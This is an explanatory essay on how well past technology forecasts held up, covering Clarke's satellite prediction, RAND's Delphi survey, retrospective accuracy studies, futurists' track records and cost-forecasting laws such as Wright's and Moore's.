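# How well people have assessed technologies before they existed, and what this means for AI

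## What does it mean to assess a technology that does not exist yet?

Technology assessment is the organised study, usually for a government, of what a technology may become and what effects it may have. Some of it concerns technologies that nobody has built yet. Armed forces want to know which weapons to expect, legislatures want to know what to fund or restrict, and companies want to know which inventions will make their products obsolete. Since the 1940s, people have tried to answer these questions systematically, using calculations from physics, polls of experts, trend lines, written scenarios and official inquiries. Governments now ask the same questions about future artificial intelligence (AI).

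An assessment can correctly describe how a technology will work but misjudge when it will arrive, as happened with the communications satellite. In February 1945 Arthur C. Clarke, a British air force electronics officer and later a famous novelist, wrote a letter to the radio magazine Wireless World, published as *Peacetime Uses for V2* (1945). Clarke wrote that a satellite at the correct distance would circle the Earth once every 24 hours and so stay above one spot. Three of them, 120 degrees apart, could relay television to the whole planet. Clarke thought this was "perhaps half a century ahead", or about 1995.

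That October Clarke published the calculation in a full article in Wireless World. The orbit has a radius of 42,000 km. A simple aerial at that distance would have to radiate 94 kW to deliver the field strength that American regulators required for FM radio. An array that concentrated its beam on the Earth would need about 80 times less power, or 1.2 kW. London's television service had needed about 3 kW to cover an area less than fifty miles in radius. The rocket would have to reach 8 km per second, plus another 2 km per second to allow for air resistance and course corrections. Sunlight would supply the electricity.

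Clarke's physics was sound. Engineers had a working satellite in a 24-hour orbit in 1963, according to the historian David Whalen (Whalen, in *Communications Satellites*), and commercial service began in 1965. Boeing's *Olympic moment* (2026) recounts how the satellite Syncom 3 carried live television of the 1964 Tokyo Olympics abroad. Clarke's February date was some thirty years too late. By October he was more hopeful, and suggested that even local television networks might have a working life of only 20 to 30 years. That fits the 1960s much better, but it rested partly on the mistaken belief that atomic power had "at one bound brought space travel half a century nearer". The early satellites were launched by converted ballistic missiles, not atomic rockets.

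Clarke also expected a station with living quarters and a regular supply rocket. The crew's job, according to CBS News' *The day Arthur C. Clarke helped invent the future*, would include replacing worn-out vacuum tubes, since nobody had yet invented the transistor. The real satellites flew empty. (The transistor is only part of the explanation. Whalen notes that the early satellites still used a kind of vacuum tube, the travelling-wave tube, as their basic communications component.)

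### The four claims

Clarke made four claims that each need different evidence: that the system was feasible, when it would come, what stood in its way, and how it would affect communications.

A feasibility claim is about what physical law and available materials permit. A working machine proves it right. Proving it wrong is harder, because a failed project shows only that one design failed. The US Defense Department's ADVENT was the first major project for a 24-hour satellite. It was canceled in 1962 without ever flying, and Whalen reports that this seemed to end the prospects for such satellites in general. Syncom, another 24-hour satellite, reached orbit the next year. To refute a feasibility claim, a critic has to find an error in the calculation, or a physical law or material limit that the design breaks. A claim that a technology is impossible can be refuted by a single working example,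 but even many failures don't quite prove it.

Even a predicted date can be checked only after someone decides what counts as arrival. For Clarke's system, it could be the first working satellite (1963), the first commercial one (1965) or the first network to cover the globe (1969). Clarke's October article also described reception with dishes about a foot across. Whalen, writing in the 1990s, thought Clarke's vision would come true only when companies sold television directly to viewers with such dishes, and by that standard "half a century" was nearly exact. In the February letter, Clarke mentioned only coverage, so the 1960s are the fairer choice, but the definition of arrival can change the size of the error by decades.

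A bottleneck is the component, input or problem that determines when a technology first works. To check a claim about a bottleneck, a historian has to find out what the builders solved last and whether the machine then worked. If the machine works without something that a forecaster called indispensable, as communications satellites worked without crews, the forecaster was wrong about the bottleneck even though the technology was feasible, as predicted. A bottleneck can also belong to one design rather than to the technology as a whole. The ADVENT satellite weighed 500 to 1,000 pounds and could fly only with Centaur, a new upper stage that was not fully reliable until 1968. Hughes Aircraft's Syncom satellite launched on the smaller Delta rocket, so it did not have to wait for Centaur.

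Claims about effects take longest to settle. Settling them requires measurements after many people have used the technology, and some estimate of what would have happened without it. Users also find purposes the designers did not have in mind. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), an American study for the defence and intelligence agencies, gives the example of GPS, the satellite navigation system, which the military built for its own needs and civilians now use to find lost pets and patients with Alzheimer's disease. Effects can also fade. Whalen writes that in 1965 the first commercial satellite offered almost ten times the capacity of the undersea telephone cables at almost a tenth of the price, and that satellites kept this price advantage until the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable in the late 1980s. A prediction that satellites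 would undercut cables would therefore have looked right in 1975 and much less so in 1990.

### The main methods

A feasibility argument uses known science to calculate whether a device can be built, regardless of whether anyone has tried. It starts from physical laws, measured properties of materials and a specified design, and derives a limit on performance. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, used the term exploratory engineering for designing machines that obey known physics but cannot yet be made. Phoenix quotes Drexler's rules in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. The designer rejects any device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need materials stronger than those that accepted physical models describe. The remaining designs give "lower bounds to the performance achievable", meaning that a future machine could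 do at least this well. Drexler was explicit that these arguments do not show when a machine will be built. In a passage that appears in *My Critique Of Drexler*, he describes the subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", as opposed to the time-bound consequences of human actions.

People disagree about how much such a calculation can prove. In 2006 a National Research Council committee reviewed Drexler's proposal for factories that assemble products molecule by molecule. According to Drexler's own summary, reprinted in The New Atlantis, the committee accepted that his analysis rested on established science and addressed the major technical questions, but held that theoretical calculations were insufficient. Two years earlier Phoenix, an advocate of the idea, had argued that scientists should either point to a specific error or say "I don't know". That is a fair rule for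 critics, but the absence of known errors does not show that the machine would work, because the design may leave out something that only an experiment would reveal.

Expert elicitation means collecting experts' estimates in a structured way. The best-known form is the Delphi survey, in which experts answer in several anonymous rounds, see the group's answers and may revise their own. Gordon and Helmer ran one at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked largely for the US military, and describe it in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects from automation to future weapons, each received four questionnaires about two months apart.

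The panel on scientific breakthroughs began by listing inventions that its members thought were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items. In the second round, each expert divided a probability for each item across a series of time intervals, and Gordon and Helmer used these to work out the year by which that expert gave the item an even chance of being achieved. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975, with the middle half of the answers between 1972 and 1988. In the third round, the experts saw where the group agreed and disagreed, and those with outlying views had to give reasons. The middle half of the answers on chemical control of hereditary defects narrowed from 1982–2033 to 1989–2015.

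The method turns a panel's opinions into a median date with a spread. Anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of persuasive talkers and people's reluctance to abandon opinions they have stated in public. But the spread can narrow without anyone having learned anything. Gordon and Helmer had reworded some questions between rounds and the panel's membership had changed, and they could only conjecture why the answers converged.

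Trend extrapolation takes dated measurements of a quantity, such as cost or speed, and assumes that its past rate of change will continue. It gives either the quantity's value in a future year or the year in which it crosses some threshold. If a quantity *y* grows at a steady rate *r*, it reaches the threshold *y\** after ln(*y\**/*y*)/*r* years. The experience curve uses cumulative production instead of time, with unit cost falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. At 20% per doubling, three doublings reduce the cost to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51% of its starting value. The weak point is usually the threshold. The calculation gives the year in which a battery reaches a certain price, but forecasters need a separate argument that drivers will switch to electric cars at that price.

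Scenario writing starts from assumptions about what drives events and produces several accounts of how things might go, often without probabilities. Gudowsky, Peissl and colleagues (2012) insist that such exercises show different paths the future could take, rather than predict which one it will take, and so give decision-makers more to consider. A set of scenarios can therefore be useful without being right or wrong, which makes it very hard to score for accuracy.

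In a component readiness review, engineers break the proposed machine into parts and grade each part by the evidence that it works. They usually use the technology readiness level (TRL) scale, which runs from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (system proven in use). The parts with the lowest grades are the candidates for the bottleneck. To forecast when an invention will arrive, the National Research Council recommends a similar approach of working out the sequence of underlying technologies and tools it needs, then estimating when each will emerge. A component readiness review judges a particular design, so a review of ADVENT would have identified Centaur as a likely bottleneck but given little indication of whether a lighter satellite could do without it.

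Official technology assessment is the broadest of these methods and often uses the others. A legislature or ministry asks a question, and a team of engineers, natural and social scientists, and sometimes philosophers writes a report on what the technology may do and how the government could respond. The report is mainly about the technology's effects. If the team gives an arrival date at all, they often take it from someone else's forecast.

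### From war research to parliaments

Feasibility arguments guided governments during the Second World War and just after it, including the 1940 memorandum on a uranium bomb and a 1946 study of an Earth satellite. The US Air Force's practice of surveying a whole field of future technology dates from September 1944, when General Henry Arnold, head of the Army Air Forces, asked the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán to study jet propulsion, atomic energy, electronics and many other subjects. Arnold wanted the study to treat existing equipment only as a basis for the "boldest predictions" (Gorn, 1994, *Prophecy Fulfilled*, an official Air Force history). Von Kármán recruited about three dozen experts, and in the spring of 1945 he took a group to Europe, where they examined a hidden German research centre near Braunschweig. The resulting studies, *Where We Stand* and *Toward New Horizons*, became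 the model for Air Force forecasts in 1957–58, 1964 and 1975, according to *Harnessing the Genie*, a history of those forecasts.

Von Kármán essentially gathered eminent people and let them think. In the 1960s, researchers at RAND tried to collect opinion more rigorously. RAND traces the Delphi method to its own work in the late 1940s, but Gordon and Helmer still found a "near-vacuum" of tested techniques for long-range forecasting when they began. They argued only that governments plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead whether or not anyone can foresee those decades, so governments rely on intuition anyway and might as well collect it with care. Helmer was more confident by 1967. His *Analysis of the Future* described a new climate in which planners were replacing "haphazard intuitive gambles" with craftsmanlike analysis.

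Parliaments came to the subject with a different worry, which Senator Edward Bartlett voiced in a 1963 speech. He complained that congressional committees too often took expert advice on a programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reprints the speech in its account of how Congress created that office in 1972 to report on the physical, economic, social and political effects of new technologies. European parliaments followed from the late 1980s, according to Schmidt's *Technology and the future* (2022).

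In 1980 David Collingridge raised what became the standard objection to the new field. He argued that people can identify a technology's harmful effects only after it has developed and spread, and that any earlier warning would be too uncertain to justify disruptive controls. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Towards a prospective technology assessment*, called this "only partly true" and proposed a form of assessment with three requirements. It should begin during the research itself. It should examine the intentions behind the research and its realistic potential, because the consequences cannot yet be seen. It should also aim to shape the work, with the scientists and funders taking part. Schmidt later added a fourth requirement, close technical study of the field's core science, and saw reason for optimism because many new technologies extend or combine older ones whose side effects are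 already known. That helps most when a technology has a close predecessor, as a new kind of nuclear reactor does, and least when it is really novel. Liebert and Schmidt did not claim to predict dates, and wrote of the future that "a prediction is impossible".

### Forecasts and conditional assessments

A forecast is a claim that something will happen by a given date, while a conditional assessment is a claim that it will happen if certain requirements are met, such as someone solving a technical problem and someone else paying for the work. Clarke's "half a century" was a forecast. The October calculation was mostly conditional: if a rocket can reach the orbit, a transmitter of about a kilowatt will serve a hemisphere. Feasibility arguments and readiness reviews tend to produce conditional assessments, while Delphi surveys and trend lines produce forecasts.

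If a forecast says that X will happen by a certain date and defines X clearly, anyone can check it on that date. A conditional assessment says that X will follow if Y happens, so it can be checked only if Y happens. It is then right if X follows and wrong if X doesn't, although people have to agree how long to wait before calling it wrong. An author who picks conditions that are hard to meet can go a whole career without being shown wrong.

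A forecast that a technology will appear depends on the chance of funding as well as on technical judgement. An engineer might give a machine a 90% chance of being built if it is funded and 5% if it is not, and put the chance of funding at 20%. The overall forecast is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 22%. If the machine is not funded and never appears, the 22% forecast scores well, but the 90% estimate, which was the engineer's technical judgement, cannot be scored. The funded cases are also not a fair sample of the rest, because sponsors tend to fund what already looks promising.

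Conditions are also often vague. "If the materials problem is solved" can be read so broadly that it means "if the machine works", and then the statement is empty. The National Research Council gives a more precise condition, which it calls a signpost. It describes a battery on the market that beats petrol on energy per unit of mass, energy per unit of volume and the price of that energy. Anyone could check whether such a battery exists. But a precise condition can still be unnecessary, since millions of electric cars have since been sold with batteries that hold far less energy per kilogram than petrol.

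Assessments can also change the thing they assess. Gordon and Helmer listed self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies among the objections to their own method. A general who commissions a study of missiles can then fund them, and a warning that leads to a ban will look like a false alarm. This problem affects plain forecasts too, but it is worse for conditional ones because the people who read them often decide whether the condition is met.

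Some authors would not judge forecasts by their accuracy. The National Research Council measures a forecast's success by the value of its insights, and *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* proposes judging a forecast by whether it helps to separate genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty. These standards may well be enough for planners, but they can't distinguish a good method from a persuasive one. To do that, someone has to write down beforehand what would count as Y, what would count as X and how long X may take after Y, and then give separate probabilities for Y and for X given Y.

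## How accurate were past technology forecasts when someone checked?

Few twentieth-century forecasters wrote down what would count as a correct forecast, so the researchers who score them decades later have to set their own criteria. The success rates these researchers publish range from 14% to 76%, partly because their criteria differ.

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. The horizon is the number of years between making a forecast and the date it names, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years either way and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, used the same rule, except that when a forecaster had given a range of dates, the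 event had to fall inside it.

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked only whether each technology existed by the forecast date, so they did not penalize a forecast if the technology arrived early. A technology counted as existing if someone in any technologically developed country had built a complete system and qualified it through tests, which is level 8 on the technology readiness scale. It also counted if a company was selling the system or anyone was using it, even experimentally.

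Suppose that in 1990 someone forecast a machine for 2000, and it appeared in 1994. The forecast fails under the 30% rule, which allows 1997 to 2003, but passes under the readiness rule. If the machine had appeared in 2002, the forecast would pass under the 30% rule and fail under the readiness rule. Clarke's 1945 forecast of a satellite in "half a century" is a real example. The 30% rule allows 1980 to 2010, so the working satellite of 1963 came too early for the forecast to pass, but it passes under the readiness rule.

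The 30% rule therefore mainly tests whether the predicted date was right, while the readiness rule comes closer to testing whether the technology was feasible by a deadline. Neither rule measures whether the forecaster identified the right bottleneck or foresaw the technology's effects.

### Trends against experts

Fye and colleagues' study grew out of an analysis of 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department. They tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two, its method and its time horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but expert forecasts included the highest number of events that eventually happened, so they concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

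Mullins, who had worked on that study too, repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. The foundation picked 17 documents, including the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and two NASA studies. One turned out to contain no original forecasts. The other 16 yielded 761 forecasts clear enough to check, and Mullins could establish what had happened for 435 of them. Only 128 were about technology, and 37% of those succeeded. The rest covered population, the economy, energy, natural resources and the environment, with economic forecasts the worst at 18%. These are the results for the five methods with more than a handful of forecasts:

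| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert judgment | 61 | 16% | 2 (60 forecasts from one of them) |

The table's last column makes it hard to justify ranking the methods by these results. Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts come from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 Delphi survey at RAND, so the 16% is in effect one group's score from one year, and we can't tell from it how another panel would have done.

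The scoring also put that survey at a disadvantage. In Mullins's data, the forecast is the middle half of the panel's dates, so reliable weather forecasts, for example, were due to be in use between 1972 and 1988. But that range shows how closely the experts agreed, not how sure they were. If every expert had named 1975, the range would have been a single year, however doubtful each of them felt. When a forecast counts as correct only if the event falls within the stated range, a panel scores worse the more its members agree.

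The panel also did worse on longer-range forecasts. About a quarter of the expert forecasts were for more than 35 years ahead, and all of those failed. Other forecasts were worded too vaguely to score with confidence. The panel expected soldiers to have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984. Mullins recorded an error of 42 years because the bazooka dates from 1942, but admitted that the researchers had probably misunderstood the panel. The statistical tests exclude this forecast as an outlier. Another forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. In *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for the foundation, asks whether a machine that could beat people at chess but do nothing else would qualify.

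The lead of quantitative trends is also fragile. Half of their 38 successes come from one document, NASA's *Outlook for Space*, in which 19 of 28 forecasts were right. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends drops to about 37%, level with models. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization also used quantitative trends, and only two of its ten forecasts succeeded. Success rates therefore varied as much between documents that used the same method as between methods.

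Mullins's figures also don't support the idea that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. After Mullins removed 12 outliers, about two-thirds of the events in forecasts based on quantitative trends happened at some time, compared with one-third of those the experts predicted. When the events did happen, the experts' dates were off by ten years on average, compared with about five for the trend forecasts. These results again mostly reflect one RAND survey, so they don't refute the earlier finding, but they are a reason to doubt that it holds generally.

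Both studies report that forecasters were as likely to name a date that was too early as one that was too late. This comparison leaves out events that have never happened, because they have no date. In Mullins's trimmed sample of 423 forecasts, only 236 had a date of arrival. Some of the other 187 concerned things like income or population, where "late" means little. But if we count as late the technologies that never arrived, the forecasters were too optimistic about technology.

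Mullins also claims that every method beat a random guess. The imaginary guesser picks a horizon between 1 and 36 years, and the event is equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year span. With a 30% margin, a forecast *t* years ahead is correct if the event falls within a window of 1 + 0.6*t* years, so its chance of success is (1 + 0.6*t*)/59. This averages 21% over all the horizons, higher than the experts' 17% without the outliers. Mullins tested whether each method did worse than guessing and found too little evidence that the experts did, which doesn't show that they did better.

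The baseline is doubtful because it assumes that the event happens within the 59 years, which makes guessing look easier than it is. Muehlhauser finds this baseline and the similar one in the earlier study unconvincing, and advises against drawing any major conclusions from Mullins's results. One of his reasons is that the scoring treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. For example, the researchers scored a 1967 population forecast for the year 2000 as 35 years wrong because they decided that the event had already occurred in 1965.

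### Near and far horizons

The two studies seem to disagree about whether longer-range forecasts are less accurate. According to Kott and Perconti, who summarise the earlier results, Fye and colleagues found that 38 to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years and only 14% beyond that. Mullins found that 34% succeeded at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% at more than 20, with no significant difference between them.

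Most of the disagreement comes from the forecasts each study included. Mullins included no forecasts shorter than ten years, so the study could not have detected a fall in accuracy from short horizons to long ones. Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, but these make up 60% of Mullins's sample. The two samples overlap only from 10 to 20 years, and there the results do conflict, since 14% is much less than 33%. The reason may be that Open Philanthropy selected Mullins's documents partly for analytical rigour. The many population forecasts in that sample are a less likely reason, because the technology forecasts did almost as well.

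The 30% rule also makes it easier for distant forecasts to count as correct, because the window grows from about six years wide at a ten-year horizon to about eighteen at thirty. By Mullins's formula, a random guess would succeed 12% of the time at ten years, and 31% on average at horizons from 21 to 36 years. The real forecasts beat those rates by about 22 and 6 percentage points respectively. The baseline is weak, so I would not rely on the exact numbers, but a flat success rate under a widening window is weak evidence that people forecast thirty years ahead as well as ten. Fye and colleagues used the same widening window and still found a steep drop in success at longer horizons.

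### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected forecasts from the 1990s about land warfare in 2020. They drew 81 statements from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the papers of an Army study, and a thriller by Ralph Peters, then an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and each statement received at least four scores.

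The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about information technologies, such as sensors, networks and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical ones, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The highest average was 0.95, for sensing, and the lowest was 0.50, for weapons fired at targets in direct view.

Kott and Perconti's average and the earlier study's 14% measure different things, although Kott and Perconti call theirs far higher. For example, Peters predicted in 1991 that drones would serve as scouts in 2020. Under the earlier study's 30% rule, that prediction would be correct only if they arrived between about 2011 and 2029. American drones were already scouting over Bosnia in the 1990s, so it would count as a miss, but Kott and Perconti's rule makes it a hit. Their paper gives no arrival dates, so readers cannot rescore the whole list under the 30% rule.

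Some of the predictions were also very safe. It took little foresight by the end of the 1990s to predict that "computers will be widely used on the battlefield." Kott and Perconti reasonably left out predictions that were too vague to assess, but they kept easy ones like this.

They also removed the caveats. If an author had written that a technology might be available by 2020 if some line of research went well, they scored the claim that it would be available by 2020. This turns a conditional assessment into a forecast. It penalizes authors whose condition was never met, and gives authors who listed many possibilities full credit for any that came true. Mullins, by contrast, excluded any statement that said only "may" or "could".

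The assessors knew the field well, but they all worked for the Army. So did Kott and Perconti, who argue in the paper that such forecasts are accurate enough to guide research spending. When the scores for a statement differed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of averaging, and gave special weight to the assessors they thought most knowledgeable. Having assessors from outside the Army score the same list would be a useful check.

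The gap between information and physical technologies is more believable than the overall average, because the same people scored both groups under the same rule. The physical group includes nine statements on direct-fire weapons, some predicting that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available and others that aircraft would carry them. Opposite claims can hardly both come true, which pulls the average towards 0.50. Without those nine statements, the physical group would still average only about 0.69. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

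### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The same pattern appears in a much older list. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to grade each one from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

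*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the 1967 forecasts were judged accurate. Kott and Perconti put the figure at about 80% in computing and communications and below 50% in every other field. The highest-rated forecasts were for cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and the many uses of lasers. Those for human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated. Albright suspected that computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its capabilities were already rising, and its costs falling, at a steady rate.

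Unusually, Kahn and Wiener gave some indication of how confident they were. They wrote that responsible people could be found to argue that each innovation was very likely, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive. They may instead have thought most of them likely but far from certain, and they do deny in the book that they are trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they also list 25 "less likely" innovations, which they call even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. Presumably, then, they gave everything on the first list a probability above 83%, so a result of 45% means they were badly overconfident.

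That depends on the 45% being reliable, and the eight experts differed greatly in how many innovations they passed. They agreed about satellite television, but "new techniques for keeping physically fit" could pass or fail depending on who judged it. Still, only very generous grading would raise 45% to 83%.

Without such a clue, we can learn little about a forecaster's judgment from a success rate. Someone who gives each of a hundred inventions a 45% chance and sees 45 of them arrive has judged the odds perfectly. The difficulty of the forecasts matters just as much. Muehlhauser suggests measuring it by comparing the forecasts with a simple poll from the same year or a straight-line projection, but almost none of the old collections include either.

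### The futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Sceptics replied that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future, so Karnofsky paid a small research firm, Arb Research, to check the past predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The track record of futurists seems ... fine* (2022), he explains that all three were famous for their science fiction, so he could not be accused of picking them for their accuracy.

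Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and hired contractors to help score hundreds of predictions, nearly all of them looking at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein about 35%. Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was, from things already generally known to things with no trend behind them. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, whose predictions were detailed and far from obvious, but much less by Heinlein, whose successes included predicting that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for calling a track record "fine", and that others could disagree after looking at the same list.

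Linch's 2022 post *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarizes the software engineer Dan Luu's view of the forecasting record as "overall quite bad". Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and interpreted their predictions strictly. Among those with enough clear predictions to score, the most accurate was right 10% of the time. People with deep knowledge of their own industry did much better, but Luu had chosen them from memory as examples of good predictors, so their success is less informative.

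Luu and Karnofsky could both be right, since they mostly looked at different people. But both assessed Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has long predicted accelerating progress in computing and much else. By one popular tally, 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct, or 86%, including 12 that were off by a year or two. Luu checked a list of the predictions and found 7% correct. Karnofsky relied on two projects that had scored Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and 2019, and rated the record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine", but thought the predictions were too aggressive. Luu objects that this counts "weakly true" predictions as correct when they are false as written.

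Much of this disagreement is about how much credit to give predictions that were partly right. A reader who wants to know whether Kurzweil got the general direction right can reasonably give them some credit, but someone planning around his dates should give them very little. The blog post *Futurism's Track Record* similarly concludes, from wide reading rather than a count, that futurists in general were far better than the conventional wisdom of their time at saying what would be feasible. It also concludes that they were often too optimistic about when it would happen, and poor at predicting the long-term social consequences.

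Scoring by hand is slow, and Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, tried using OpenAI's language models to do this work on a single newspaper article by Asimov. Arb's readers had found 14 predictions in it. The model o1 found 15, ten of which matched Arb's, and seven of those ten received the same score. The trial was tiny, and a score that agrees with Arb's may still be wrong. But if automation reduces the work enough, researchers could score thousands of old forecasts under several rules and see which findings hold under all of them.

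### The technologies nobody forecast

None of these studies counts false negatives, meaning technologies that arrived although the forecasters had not predicted them. Researchers extract predictions from a document and check each one, so they miss technologies that the forecaster never thought of.

Leaving out the technologies a forecaster missed can make the forecaster look much more accurate than they were. Suppose someone names ten technologies and eight of them arrive, giving a published success rate of 80%. If forty important technologies arrived in that field over the same period, the forecaster foresaw only 20% of them. A forecaster who names only a few safe bets will have a high success rate but miss most of the technologies that arrive.

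Predictions that something will not happen partly solve this problem, because checking them can reveal developments that forecasters wrongly ruled out. Mullins found no such predictions in the sample. Kott and Perconti's list has a few, including one that battlefield networks would lack the capacity to distribute images. A 2011 study by Parente and Anderson-Parente, which Kott and Perconti describe, checked 18 scenarios for mental health care that were thirty years old. Forecasters had expected nine to happen and nine not to, and they were right about 13. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in twenty. This design still misses any development that nobody thought to put on the list.

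To count the important technologies that forecasts missed, researchers would need a separate list of those that did arrive, drawn up by people who had not seen the forecasts. They would have to decide whether the smartphone is one technology or several, and which omissions should count against an author, since a book on tank warfare need not cover vaccines. Kott and Perconti consider the lack of such a count a more serious limitation than any difficulty their assessors had with vague wording. They warn that an army that fails to foresee a critical weapon may first encounter it in the hands of an enemy.

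## Do measured trends predict better than expert judgment?

Quantitative trends scored best in Mullins's collection, but their lead was fragile. Product costs allow a cleaner test, because researchers have yearly figures and don't have to interpret anyone's wording. They can test a formula by hindcasting, which means fitting it to the early years of a series, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecast with the actual costs.

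### Two formulas for falling costs

In the simpler formula, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Forecasters call it Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. They now apply it to products as different as hard drives and beer:

cost = *a* × e^(−*mt*)

Here *a* is the starting cost, *t* the number of years since then and *m* the rate of decline.

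The other formula is the experience curve, also called Wright's law after the engineer Theodore Wright, who proposed it for aircraft in 1936:

cost = *a* × (cumulative production)^(−*b*)

If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−*b*) = 0.8, which gives *b* = 0.32. After five doublings, manufacturers have made 32 times as many units as at the start, and the cost is 0.8^5, or 33%, of the original.

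Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as cumulative production grows at a steady rate. Suppose cumulative production doubles every three years and costs fall 20% with each doubling, or 7.2% a year. If the doubling time then drops to 18 months, Wright's law implies that costs will fall by about 14% a year, while Moore's law still gives 7.2%.

The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels. If production itself makes panels cheaper, buying more now will bring the price down sooner. But Lafond, Bailey and colleagues acknowledge in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that the curve alone can't establish this. Lower prices also lead people to buy more, and some technologies have improved greatly before anyone produced them in quantity.

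### How large were the errors?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas for forecasting the costs of technologies. They used data on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For every possible year in a series, they fitted each formula to the earlier data and forecast the later costs, which gave 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

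They report that the square root of the logarithmic error grew at "a typical rate of 2.5% per year". Converted into costs, their estimates imply that a typical ten-year forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and a twenty-year forecast by about 3. The choice of technology mattered roughly ten times as much as the choice of formula.

These tests also favored Wright's law because the researchers supplied the real figures for later production, which a forecaster at the time would have had to guess. Even so, Lafond and colleagues found it only slightly better than Moore's law on 51 products. They attribute this to cumulative production being a running total, which smooths out good and bad years and so usually looks like steady growth. For solar modules, costs fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318. Dividing the first rate by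 the second gives 0.38, the same exponent they got by fitting Wright's law directly.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to know in advance how wrong a forecast was likely to be. They treated the cost of a technology as drifting downwards at a steady average rate, with a random shock each year that is never undone. If *K* is the typical size of the shocks and the forecaster has measured *m* yearly changes, the variance of the error after *τ* years is

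*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from misjudging the average rate. For a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes, the bracket equals 10 + 20, so two-thirds of the variance comes from the poorly measured trend. With 33 yearly changes, the bracket falls to about 13, and the typical error is a third smaller.

They tested this with 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of data. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, once they allowed for one year's shock carrying over into the next. Without that correction, the predicted squared errors were too small by about half. Fast-improving technologies also had larger shocks, so forecasts for them, which attract the most attention, are the least certain. Some series changed direction, but not often or sharply enough to make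 the forecasts useless. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. The 13 they dropped included crude oil, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster working early in a technology's record could not have known which group it would end up in. Nagy and colleagues did not select for falling costs, but they did require at least ten years of production data. Both studies therefore leave out technologies that failed before reaching the market or soon after. Both studies support confidence in cost forecasts for established products, but not the much broader claim that trends can predict inventions.

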